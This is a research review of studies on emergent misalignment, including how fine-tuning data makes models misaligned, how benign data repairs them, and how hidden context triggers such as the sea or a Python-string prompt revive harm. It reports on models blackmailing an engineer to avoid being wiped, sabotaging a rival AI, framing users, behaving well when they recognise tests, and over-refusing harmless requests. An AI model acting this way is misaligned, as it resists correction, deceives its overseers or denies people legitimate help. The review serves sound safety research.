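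Rao and colleagues also found that the gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient at each training step, was lower on safe answers than on risky ones. They suggest that the model may resist misalignment and need larger updates to become misaligned. A simpler explanation, based on the one-step formula, is that safe advice gets little weight because it is close to what this model wrote before any harmful training. The lower norm is therefore consistent with the old behaviour remaining easy to restore, but it does not show that anything in the model opposes harmful training.

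These results all come from one base model and two kinds of advice. Other models may recover at different speeds, and eight questions are a small sample of what a user might ask.

### Adding good data during harmful training

Companies that let customers fine-tune their models could add benign examples to the customers' data instead of repairing the models later. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 harmful examples about code, law, medicine or security. They mixed in 5% extra benign data, or about 270 ordinary requests with helpful answers.

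They chose these examples either at random or by a score:

s = (L_misaligned − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε).

L is the average loss per token on the good answer, so it is high when a model assigns the answer a low probability. L_misaligned is the average of L across several misaligned models, none of them trained on the customer's dataset. L_aligned is the original aligned model's loss, and ε is a small constant that keeps the score from becoming extreme when L_aligned is close to zero. An answer scores high when it is likely under the aligned model but unlikely under the misaligned ones. Under the one-step formula, these examples would gain weight as soon as the model started to become misaligned. The team also removed refusals from the selected examples because they led to incoherent answers.

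The table shows percentages averaged over the four domains. The persona vector method adds an "evil" direction to the model's internal activity during training, so that training shifts the weights less in that direction.

| Defence during training | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers in the trained domain | Incoherent answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.1 |
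| 5% benign data, random | 2.2 | 35.5 | 18.5 |
| 5% benign data, selected | 1.0 | 36.3 | 13.4 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 1.3 |
| Persona vector | 0.8 | 22.8 | 4.1 |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5 | 34.6 | 14.0 |

Random benign examples reduced general misalignment by almost 90% but had no effect on harmful answers in the trained domain. Kaczér and colleagues count the second result as a success, because a fine-tuning service should let customers teach the behaviour they want. But it also means the benign data mostly confined the harm to the trained domain without removing it there. Each figure in the table averages one training run per domain, so small differences between the methods may be noise.

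The other defences can interfere with harmless tasks. The KL penalty prevented the model from learning arithmetic in which symbols such as plus and minus had swapped meanings. At the first level with swapped symbols, the model solved none of the problems, compared with 30% after ordinary fine-tuning. The persona vector interfered with reinforcement learning on maths problems. Ordinary training raised a smaller model's accuracy from 66% to 91%, but with the vector added, accuracy stayed at 66% or fell to 38%, depending on the vector's strength. Mixing in benign data did not interfere with these tasks.

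Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about benign data in a study of "selective generalization", which means learning a skill broadly without picking up an unwanted disposition. They trained Qwen3-8B on bad medical advice mixed with about 300 examples of good assistant behaviour. The good examples did not prevent the misalignment from spreading unless they were weighted much more heavily, and then the model learned the medical task less well. A KL penalty gave a better trade-off between preventing misalignment and learning the task.

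The two teams may disagree partly because they used different alignment thresholds. Kaczér and colleagues used the usual 30, while Azarbal and colleagues used 80 because the original model never scored lower. A few hundred benign examples could eliminate flagrantly harmful answers and still leave many that are worse than the original model's. Kaczér and colleagues also applied their KL penalty to the harmful training examples, which directly opposes learning them, whereas Azarbal and colleagues applied theirs to the good examples.

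Good examples also seem to protect best on subjects close to their own. In another experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on greatest-common-divisor problems in which users proposed only correct answers. The model learned to agree, and afterwards it also confirmed users' false claims about other maths, capital cities and medicine. Only examples of disagreement about common divisors reduced its sycophancy on that subject, though the results varied a lot between runs.

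Epifano used good data differently, correcting some of the harmful examples before training. A model trained on the original dataset, which contained equal numbers of bad medical answers and ordinary chat examples, gave misaligned answers to 28.5% of general questions. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers after deleting some of the bad medical answers or replacing them with correct answers to the same questions.

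| Share of bad answers changed | Deleted | Replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4 | 24.8 |
| 25% | 26.8 | 19.5 |
| 50% | 26.3 | 14.1 |

The difference in the first row could be chance, but the other two are statistically significant. Deleting half of the bad answers barely helped, while correcting the same half halved the misalignment rate. Rewording bad answers without correcting them did not clearly help, so the improvement probably came from the content of the corrections. When Epifano deleted a quarter of the bad answers and added correct answers to new medical questions, the misalignment rate was 23.1%, roughly midway between the rates for deletion and correction.

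Replacing a quarter of the bad answers also raised the quality of the model's medical advice by 17.3 points out of 100. For a developer who wants good medical advice, correcting bad examples in the data therefore improves the advice and reduces the side effects of training on them.

### Misalignment that returns with the training context

If a model still behaves harmfully in the original domain after training on benign data, a prompt on another topic may bring the behaviour back if it resembles that domain. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested this in *Conditional misalignment*, using models that seemed safe on standard questions.

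One of their datasets consisted of recipes. Every recipe with fish or seafood contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal. GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20% poisoned recipes gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the team added a reference to the sea, the model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time to a user who wanted to make a quick buck "in the maritime industry", and 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip. In an interview with Qureshi (2026) for the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, Evans says the model might suggest freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but might suggest stealing cargo from ships when the question mentions the maritime industry.

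The harm therefore depended on the sea coming up, but it was still broad, since stealing cargo has nothing to do with recipes. Dubiński and colleagues propose that harmful training changes both a model's general tendencies and its tendencies in particular contexts. Benign data counters the general change, because a model that behaves badly everywhere would do poorly on the normal recipes, but nothing in the data discourages bad behaviour when the sea comes up. This fits the finding by Soligo and colleagues that models normally learn the general solution rather than the narrow one. Here the benign examples favour learning an extra condition, and the model learns a loose one.

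The team found the same pattern with insecure code. They used the standard questions, and the trigger was a system prompt with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. The table compares misalignment rates with and without a trigger.

| Training | Model | Ordinary questions | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
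| 90% insecure code, 10% good chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% good chat | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chats | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |

Good chat data hid the misalignment on the standard questions even when 90% of the examples were harmful. In Epifano's experiment, by contrast, a model trained on half bad medical advice and half chat was openly misaligned. Code looks very different from conversation, which may make it easier for a model to learn separate behaviours for the two. Epifano's single rank-1 adapter may also have had too little capacity to learn the distinction.

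Corrective fine-tuning after the harmful training worked much better than mixing the two kinds of data. Before any repair, coding cues raised GPT-4o's misalignment rate to 65%. Fine-tuning on 10,000 good conversations removed nearly all of this triggered misalignment, lowering the rate to 0.41%. That is about ten times the rate without the trigger, but only about ten answers in 2,400. One likely reason the separate repair worked better is that it contains no harmful examples, whereas those in a mixture keep reinforcing the conditional behaviour until training ends. A repair with 140 examples, like the one by Wang and colleagues, might leave more triggered misalignment. Their low misalignment scores come from ordinary questions, so they don't show whether coding cues would still trigger it.

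The last row of the table changes the interpretation of Betley and colleagues' educational control, which had seemed to produce no broad misalignment. After this training, GPT-4.1 shows broad misalignment when a question comes with a similar classroom explanation. Training on secure code produced almost none under the same test, so the explanation alone does not cause it. GPT-4o was barely affected, with a rate of 0.3%.

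Inoculation can hide a behaviour while strengthening it. The team used a dataset with 90 harmless facts that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a taste for Wagner. After ordinary training on this dataset, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers to questions formatted like the training data. When the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" was used during training, seven of ten models did so at most 1% of the time. Restoring that prompt at test time raised the rate to almost 100%.

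Changes to the training data can weaken these triggers. After GPT-4.1 was trained on wrong trivia answers it had written itself, the inoculation prompt produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. Training DeepSeek-V3.1 on a reasoning model's answers, with the reasoning included, reduced its rate of triggered misalignment from 18.4% to 3.1%. Anthropic's inoculated models also learned from their own answers and reasoning, which may be one reason inoculation worked well for them.

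### How much a clean score rules out

Suppose a repaired model gives no misaligned answers when researchers ask the eight standard questions 100 times each. If the answers are independent, the true rate of misaligned answers to those questions is probably below 0.4%. This improves on a rate of 20% and is good evidence that the model is no longer generally misaligned.

The 800 answers are much weaker evidence about rare contexts. In one of the GPT-4o mixtures, the coding prompt caused misaligned answers 22% of the time. If a trigger with that effect appeared in 1% of real conversations, it would make 0.22% of answers misaligned. A test of 800 answers could easily miss that, even if its questions were a random sample of real use. If none of the questions contains the trigger, asking them more often won't help. Evans points out to Qureshi that if a billion people use a model, even a one-in-1,000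 chance of serious misbehaviour could harm many of them.

The gap between ordinary tests and real use can also be far larger than in these small experiments. Dubiński and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on models that learned to cheat on coding tasks. Safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the misalignment remained in tests where the model acted with tools. Current models are commonly used for such tasks, so the remaining misalignment does not depend on an obscure trigger.

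Evans expects narrow beneficial fine-tuning to generalize in a misaligned model much as narrow harmful fine-tuning does in an aligned one. But he argues that almost any kind of misalignment is a failure, whereas developers want one particular kind of good behaviour and want it to be extremely reliable. Beneficial fine-tuning could therefore generalize as broadly as harmful fine-tuning and still fall short of what developers need.

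Testing a repaired model with prompts that resemble the harmful data would catch more of the remaining misalignment, but a developer has to know or guess what that data was. When they can't, measuring the model's internal activity may help. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active with only 5% bad data, while the misalignment score was still zero. They did not establish that the feature can detect every hidden trigger, but comparing its activity before the harmful training and after the repair would give developers a second check on whether the model had returned to its earlier state.

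## Harmless training data that makes a model less safe

Benign training data can make a well-behaved model less safe, even though it can also repair a misaligned one. Checking that each example looks good is therefore not enough to predict how the training will generalize.

### Ordinary instruction data weakens refusals

Researchers knew about part of this problem before anyone had described emergent misalignment. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two assistants on public datasets of ordinary instructions and answers, including Alpaca and Dolly, a similar dataset from Databricks. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave the models 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, such as malware and fraud, and had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of answers that got the worst rating.

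| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5 → 31.8 | 0.3 → 16.1 |
| Dolly | 4.5 → 23.9 | 0.6 → 12.1 |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8 → 91.8 | 0.3 → 80.0 |

The starting rates differ because the team used a different system prompt with each dataset. Ordinary data did much less damage than the harmful examples, but a developer with no bad intentions can do this damage by accident. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse. Mixing refusals of harmful requests into Alpaca helped only partly. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was 21.8% with 250 refusals and 22.1% with 1,000, still far above its starting rate of 5.5%.

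Qi and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The model may forget some of its safety training, or training only on helpful answers may push it towards answering everything.

Newer models have the same weakness. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open models on Dolly for one pass through the data. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 (a refusal or harmless answer) to 1 (full and specific help).

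| Model | Without fine-tuning | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.026 | 0.300 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.088 | 0.204 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.095 | 0.224 |

The Llama model started out the safest and ended up the least safe, so its low initial score did not mean its refusals were robust.

The same team found that refusing harmful requests and producing harmful answers depend on largely separate weights. Removing the refusal weights from five to seven consecutive layers disabled refusal about as well as removing them from the whole model. The weights that support harmful answers were spread much more widely. These findings fit the argument in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that benign fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism that routes harmful requests to a refusal. If the rest of the model's safety training survives, that would explain why refusals are easy to lose and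 quick to restore.

### Learning to answer requests the model would have refused

An assistant would already answer most requests in an ordinary instruction dataset. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies harmless requests that a model tends to refuse because they resemble harmful ones. Training on ordinary helpful answers to these requests teaches the model to comply where it would have refused. Openly harmful fine-tuning teaches the same shift from refusing to complying, but on harmful requests.

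The team found that the shift carries over from harmless to harmful requests when the shift is large and there is no shortcut. A large shift means that the model would initially have refused many of the training requests. A shortcut is a superficial feature of the requests that lets the model fit the training answers without becoming less inclined to refuse in general.

The main comparison used two datasets with the same alarming words and the same harmless answers. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 94% of the requests in the first dataset and 91% in the second. The first dataset let the model learn a simple rule for ignoring the alarming words, and after training on it, the model refused all but 5% of harmful test requests. The second dataset had no such rule, and after training on it, the model failed to refuse 69%. Each result comes from one training run, but a gap of 64 points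 is unlikely to be noise.

The one-step formula helps explain both conditions. If a model can only answer or refuse, the weight on a helpful training answer equals the model's current chance of refusing. A request the model refuses 3% of the time gets a weight of 0.03, while one it refuses 88% of the time gets 0.88, about 29 times as much. A shortcut makes the inner product with harmful requests small, because learning to ignore a predictable word barely changes how the model responds to a request for malware.

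Another of the team's experiments fits this explanation. They kept the training answers the same and varied only the wording of the harmless requests, so that the model's initial refusal rate ranged from 6% to 88%. As that rate rose, the average harmfulness of the model's answers to harmful requests after training rose steadily from 1.07 to 2.03 on a scale from 1 to 5.

The next table uses the same scale to compare three kinds of training data.

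| Training data | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 1.04 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Harmless requests that the model often refused | 2.56 | 2.82 | 2.08 |
| Openly harmful examples | 4.74 | 4.64 | 4.59 |

A content filter flagged none of the examples used for the middle row, so a company that screens customers' data for harmful content would probably have accepted them. The openly harmful examples still reduced the model's safety much more.

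Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions barely changed these models, unlike the ones Qi and colleagues and Orgad and colleagues tested. Wang, Hu and colleagues used only 1,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca, and they trained at a fifth of Orgad and colleagues' learning rate. How much ordinary data weakens refusals probably depends on settings like these.

The evidence that harmless and harmful data change a model's weights in the same way is weaker. The team examined the weights where their harmless dataset's effect differed most from that of ordinary instructions. In those weights, the changes from the harmless dataset had a cosine similarity of 0.13 to the changes from one harmful dataset and 0.23 to those from another, compared with 0.04 and 0.20 for ordinary instructions. These differences are small, so harmless and harmful training may still change the weights in mostly different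 ways.

### Ninety harmless facts that identify Hitler

A model that has lost its refusals does not necessarily have bad values. In December 2025, Betley, Evans and colleagues reported that harmless examples did change the values a model expressed. They fine-tuned a GPT model on answers about 90 biographical details, such as a favourite soup, composer and philosopher. All of the answers match Adolf Hitler, but his name does not appear. No single answer is enough to identify him, since many people like Wagner, for example.

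Evans told Qureshi that the fine-tuned model gave its name as Adolf Hitler and correctly named Hitler's mother. It also expressed Hitler's political views and talked about expanding Germany's territory. However, the GPT-4.1 model that Dubiński and colleagues trained on such facts called itself Hitler in only a minority of answers.

The researchers' most important control was to exclude political topics from the training data. The model could not have learned the political views from the examples, so it must have drawn on what it had learned about Hitler in pretraining. The researchers also found a similar effect with US presidents, even early ones who appear much less often in pretraining text, so the effect is not limited to villains or to figures as notorious as Hitler.

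Checking examples one at a time would miss this because each answer is very weak evidence on its own. Suppose each answer is only 1.2 times as likely to come from Hitler as from some other person. If the answers are independent, 90 of them together are 1.2⁹⁰, or about 13 million, times as likely to come from Hitler. Real biographical facts are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but many weak clues can still identify one person.

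Under the persona account, the same should happen with good characters, because this calculation doesn't depend on whether the person is good or bad. The results with presidents support this prediction for identity, but Evans does not say that the model also became more ethical. To test for that effect, researchers could train a model on trivial facts about someone known for honesty, exclude everything about ethics, and measure whether the model becomes more honest on unrelated subjects. They would need to start with a model that is often dishonest.

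### Refusals that spread too far

Training a model to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for malware, can also make it refuse harmless ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* reports this effect in models fine-tuned on harmful requests paired with safe refusals. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B resisted more than 90% of harmful requests, and the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B resisted more than 75%. But refusal rates also exceeded 20% on harmless requests that looked harmful. Partway through training, Qwen2.5-1.5B's probability of refusing an ordinary request reached about 10%.

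Models can also refuse harmless requests that are phrased like jailbreaks, for example as role play or a hypothetical. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model refused 17.5% of such requests.

Wang, Hu and colleagues got a far more extreme result when they kept their harmless but alarming requests and replaced the helpful answers with refusals. Before this training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 3% of ordinary instructions. It refused all of them after training on one fixed refusal, and 66.5% after training on a more varied set. Most examples in the varied set still used the same sentence, and neither dataset contained any helpful answers. The experiment shows how far refusal can spread under poor training, and typical safety training should do much less damage.

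One cause is that harmful requests contain harmless words, and the model learns to associate those words with refusing. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives the example of "inject", "drop" and "execute", which can suggest an attack but are routine terms in database programming. It proposes adding harmless training requests that contain the same words, so that the model has to learn to distinguish them from harmful ones.

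The form of the training answer matters too. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) splits refusals into the statement that declines the request and the rationale that explains why. The statement was one cause of false refusals. Training on the rationales alone reduced false refusals and only rarely made the model less safe.

Excessive refusal is roughly the reverse of the effect in *Safety Offset Learning*. A model represents harmful requests much like the harmless ones that resemble them, so training it to refuse the harmful ones also makes it refuse more of the harmless ones. Training it to answer the harmless ones can make it answer the harmful ones as well. Every example in both cases can be appropriate on its own, but the model can't learn to distinguish the two kinds of request from a dataset that contains only refusals or only answers.

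### Three effects that are easy to confuse

After fine-tuning, a model may give more harmful answers because it refuses less often, has taken on a bad persona, or has become less competent. These changes can occur together, but different tests detect each one.

| Effect | Typical behaviour | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of refusals | Helps users who ask for something harmful | Openly harmful requests |
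| Bad persona | Volunteers harm to users who did not ask for it | Harmless open-ended questions |
| Damage to competence | Gives wrong or incoherent answers | Tests of knowledge and skill |

Betley and colleagues' comparison with jailbroken models had already distinguished compliance with harmful requests from emergent misalignment. Orgad and colleagues add evidence for this distinction by removing a tiny set of weights that supports harmful answers. The removal greatly reduced compliance with harmful requests, but when they then fine-tuned the model on bad advice, it only occasionally reduced emergent misalignment. Removing weights they had identified from misaligned models was much more effective at reducing emergent misalignment, and those models still learned the bad advice itself.

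A persona can also be bad in ways that have little to do with dangerous requests. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on evil, sycophantic or hallucinating characters in one domain. Each trait also appeared in other domains, including health, careers and car maintenance, though the evil trait was weaker than the other two. Similarly, Mukherjee and colleagues found that sycophancy spread further than unsafe advice in their models.

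A model that has become less competent can look misaligned, but its incompetence can also hide that it refuses less often. Qi and colleagues found that training for more passes through Alpaca did not necessarily produce more harmful answers, probably because overfitting made the model worse at answering harmful requests. Wang, Hu and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused only slightly more ordinary instructions after training on their main dataset (3.5%, compared with 3.0% before), but they did not test whether its answers to those instructions had become worse.

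Persona change is most relevant to whether good training generalizes as broadly as bad training, because both could change the assistant's character. Researchers could measure both changes with the same questions if the scoring captures improvement as well as harm.

Changes in refusal allow a narrower comparison, because a model can learn to refuse more or less often without otherwise changing how it treats people. In a rough example from Qi and colleagues, fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 91.8%. When they added 100 safety examples to the same training data, the rate was 23.0%. The safety examples prevented most of the damage, though they may mainly have preserved refusals that the model had already learned. Any such comparison should also count refusals of harmless requests as failures.

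Damage to competence matters to the comparison only as a source of error. If researchers don't measure competence separately, they may mistake a damaged model's errors for bad values, or an improved model's clearer answers for good values. The second mistake could have happened in the Harvard students' bioethics experiment.

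## Training on demonstrations compared with training on reasons

A training example can show a model good behaviour with or without explaining it. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic compared the two approaches while trying to correct a specific fault in Claude models. They also compared training data that closely resembled their tests with data that looked very different, so their experiments are directly relevant to how far good behaviour generalizes.

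### The blackmail, sabotage and framing tests

The fault appeared in the agentic misalignment evaluations, in which a model acts on its own inside a fictional company. In one version of the blackmail test, the model's goal is to serve American interests. It reads in the company's emails that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it, and that Kyle is having an affair. It can accept being wiped or threaten to expose the affair. Of the other two tests, one lets the model further its goals by sabotaging a rival AI's research, and the other by framing a user for serious crimes. Researchers call such tests honeypots because each one tempts the model to misbehave.

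Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time, according to Kutasov and colleagues. Models from other companies, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so too.

The team favours the explanation that such behaviour came from pretraining and survived because the safety training didn't cover situations like these. Almost all the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of chat conversations without tools. They argue that in an unfamiliar situation, the model treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acts as AIs in such stories usually do. The other main explanation they considered is that Anthropic's later training might have rewarded the behaviour by accident.

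To check this, they ran a small version of the later training on a smaller model. The misalignment rate fell slightly and then levelled off. It should have risen if the training was accidentally rewarding bad behaviour. But this run focused on alignment data, so it is weaker evidence about the tasks Anthropic uses to build skills such as coding.

### Ten thousand demonstrations close to the tests

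The researchers first tried training on situations much like the tests. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They kept about 10,000 of Claude's answers in which it resisted the temptation, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. The average misalignment rate across the three tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

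They then collected new answers to the same kind of scenario with an extra system prompt, which they removed before training. In the best prompt, they asked the model to be open about its uncertainty, oppose deception, argue against unjust rules and leave final decisions to people. They again kept only answers in which the model resisted. Training on these reduced the rate to about 3%.

The assistant behaves acceptably in both datasets but explains itself differently. In an answer from the first dataset, an AI that inspects fishing boats discusses its goals and the risks of a rival system at length, then rules out sabotage in a sentence or two. In an answer from the second, the assistant reasons that changing performance data would falsify records, and decides to document the problem openly and raise it through proper channels.

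| Training data for Sonnet 4 | Size (tokens) | Misaligned actions, average of three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-test scenarios, the model's ordinary good answers | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-test scenarios, answers that reason about ethics | 29 million | 3% |
| The same, with more scenarios | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

### Advice to people facing dilemmas

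The last row uses a dataset called "difficult advice", in which the user faces the dilemma of whether to break a norm or get around oversight to achieve something reasonable. The assistant only gives advice and has no tools to misuse or shutdown to avoid.

In one example, a security architect for a power grid explains that a person must approve any defensive measure that could affect more than 10% of the network, and that recent attacks have moved faster than the approvals. The architect asks whether to raise the limit so that automated systems can respond sooner. The assistant declines to choose a number. It recommends first finding out why an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests automating only measures that are easy to reverse.

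Training on three million tokens of such conversations matched the result of training on 85 million tokens of data similar to the test. If the power grid example is of typical length, the dataset holds perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 conversations, fewer than the 6,000 coding tasks that Betley and colleagues used to cause emergent misalignment.

The advice-trained model also showed the least misaligned behaviour overall in an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, in which another model probes for many kinds of bad behaviour in simulated conversations. Near-test training had greatly improved the honeypot scores but did not reduce misalignment on this assessment. The two models would have looked equally safe on the honeypot scores alone.

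Kutasov and colleagues also tested which steps in producing the advice data mattered by leaving some out. In the full method, Claude drafts a user's request and revises it to be more realistic. It then writes an answer under a prompt that encourages it to follow Anthropic's constitution, the company's document on how Claude should behave. Finally, Claude rereads the conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrites the answer to fit it better. Without the revision of the request, the misalignment rate was 2%, within the error of the full method. Without the final rewrite, it was 19%, barely better than with no training.

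Sonnet 4 wrote this data itself and improved when trained on it. It could already produce these answers when given the principles, and the training made them its default. This fits the persona account, in which fine-tuning selects a character the model has already learned, better than the idea that training taught the model values it could not previously express.

### Whether the reasons made the difference

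Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in the training data matter more than the actions. Their results support this, but the better datasets differed from the worse ones in another way.

The first 10,000 answers were selected from what Claude already wrote. Sonnet 4 resisted in about 78% of the tests before any training, so in the two-answer version of the one-step formula a good example has a weight of only 0.22. The wording was also typical of Claude, which left even less to learn. The model is ordinarily less likely to produce answers that were written under a special prompt or rewritten afterwards, so training on them should produce larger updates whatever they contain. Those larger updates could explain part of the improvement from 15% to 3%.

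The final rewrite has the same problem. It may have improved the advice as well as the explanation, and it certainly moved the answer further from the first draft. A control that rewrote answers just as heavily for clarity or tone, without adding ethics, would separate these possibilities. Such rewriting may well help less, since Jagadeesh and colleagues saw no significant gains when they rewarded general helpfulness instead of beneficial traits.

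A model can also recognize that an action is unethical and still take it. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, which reports the company's pre-release tests of that model, says that earlier Claude models often acknowledged that blackmail was unethical and then decided that their goals justified it. In one transcript of this behavior, the model calls blackmail an "ethical gray area" and goes ahead. After training on difficult advice, the model considers the same threat but rejects it as manipulation and concludes that the company's leaders have the right to replace it.

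If training examples are evidence about the assistant's character, as Marks and colleagues propose, then including explanations should help good behavior generalize. An assistant might decline to blackmail someone because it is honest, because it expects to be caught, or because it never noticed the opportunity. The action alone fits all three, but an explanation that the threat would wrong the victim fits the honest assistant much better than the other two. An honest assistant would also behave well in situations unrelated to blackmail.

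### A near-zero score and the recognition of tests

Anthropic has used near-test data in only two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Across about 52,000 prompts from the three families of tests, Sonnet 4.5 took a deceptive action twice. But Kutasov and colleagues report that in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no near-test training. This agrees with their smaller experiments, although Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 differ in many other ways.

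In over 80% of 100 artificial temptations similar to its training data, Sonnet 4.5 also remarked that it was being tested, and it took no misaligned actions in any of the 100. Anthropic's researchers then weakened directions in the model's internal activity that they associated with fiction, fakery or testing. This made the model mention tests less often, and weakening some of the directions also made it start to misbehave.

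| Test | Mentioned being tested | Misaligned actions | Misaligned actions after the intervention | Sonnet 4, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temptations similar to the training data | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Framing for financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

Equally strong changes to ten random directions caused no misaligned actions on the first test, so the model wasn't simply breaking down. Anthropic concludes that recognising tests explains only part of the improvement over earlier models.

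The size of that part varies between the tests. The most effective intervention restored most of the misbehaviour seen in Sonnet 4 on temptations like those in Sonnet 4.5's training data, but very little on research sabotage. The first result is a worst case, because the researchers tried many directions and the table shows the strongest effect. Even so, Sonnet 4.5's improvement was easiest to undo on the scenarios closest to its training.

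A model trained on thousands of artificial temptations may learn to recognize them as artificial. During Sonnet 4.5's later training, features for fake or suspicious content were among those whose activity on these prompts rose most. Anthropic did not test whether the near-test data caused this rise. Repeating the intervention on the model trained with difficult advice would help test this, since that data never presents the assistant with an artificial temptation.

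Test recognition also makes later models' scores harder to interpret. Kutasov and colleagues write that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the agentic misalignment evaluation. But Anthropic withheld the full results from the Haiku 4.5 system card, which Simon Willison quotes on his blog, because the model so often recognised the tests. The suite consists of many variants of three core scenarios, so a model that recognises one variant will probably recognise the rest.

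Kutasov and colleagues ran their training experiments on models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the models could not recognize it from pretraining. Newer models may have seen it in pretraining. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which training on documents about how evaluations are designed made models score safer, even though they never mentioned a test. A perfect score from a recent model is therefore weaker evidence than the drop from 22% to about 1% in Sonnet 4.

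### Documents and stories about a well-behaved AI

If the misbehaviour comes from what a model learned about AIs in pretraining, more text of the same kind might correct it. An experiment by Kutasov and colleagues supports that explanation of the misbehaviour. They gave the AI in a research-sabotage scenario either the name Claude or a randomly chosen one. Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often under the other names, though still fairly often as Claude. Its safety training seems to have been tied partly to the Claude character, so its good behaviour depended on context, much as the harmful behaviour did in *Conditional misalignment*.

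The team therefore tried synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on generated texts that resemble pretraining documents. They trained a base model on the documents and then on general conversations so that it could act as an assistant. They trained the comparison model without the documents.

Some of the documents were written as blog posts, academic papers or podcast transcripts discussing Claude's constitution, and others were stories about AIs that behaved well. None of the stories targeted blackmail or the other honeypots, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Narration let the writers show a character's reasons from its own point of view. The researchers had many of the AI characters display good mental health, for example by setting boundaries and handling self-criticism, but they are unsure whether this mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would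 have worked.

Training on more than 300 million tokens of documents, including some stories, reduced the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. A large set with more emphasis on positive stories reduced it from 65% to 19%. The starting rates are higher than Sonnet 4's 22% because these models had very little safety training and the figures cover only blackmail. These differences also mean the results don't show that documents work less well than advice. Still, a model that blackmails someone in a fifth of the tests is unsafe, and this training used about a hundred times as much text as the advice dataset.

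The documents work partly by teaching facts. Kutasov and colleagues converted each set of documents into questions and answers with the same content and trained separate models on them. The document-trained models recalled the constitution better and gave fewer made-up details about it. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values. They suggest that models have already learned to absorb facts from documents, whereas chat data mostly teaches them how to respond.

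A model could memorise the constitution without following it, but the experimental models that recalled it better also gave better answers about values and resorted to blackmail less. The researchers take this as a sign that the models had partly internalised the content. But the models trained on different amounts of text, and more text could have improved recall and behaviour separately. The internalisation also seems incomplete, because the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think. This gap remained even in Opus 4.5.

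### Reinforcement learning and unused tools

Developers usually follow this kind of training with reinforcement learning, which could undo it. Kutasov and colleagues compared four versions of a small Claude model. One had only general training. The other three were first trained on the constitution documents, and two of those were then trained on high-quality conversations about avoiding harm or about the model's own values. All four went through the same reinforcement learning. The versions that behaved better before reinforcement learning stayed ahead throughout it, both in avoiding bad actions and in taking admirable ones.

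This was a favourable test because the reinforcement learning used tasks that reward harmlessness. Training on tasks that reward only success might gradually undo the improvement, and the team does not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when cheating is rewarded.

Small changes to the reinforcement learning tasks also affected how well good behaviour generalized. The original tasks covered many topics, but most consisted of a harmful request or a jailbreak attempt with little or no system prompt. The researchers added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts, and left the user's message unchanged. With these changes, scores on the honeypot tests improved somewhat faster, even though the tools were never useful for the task.

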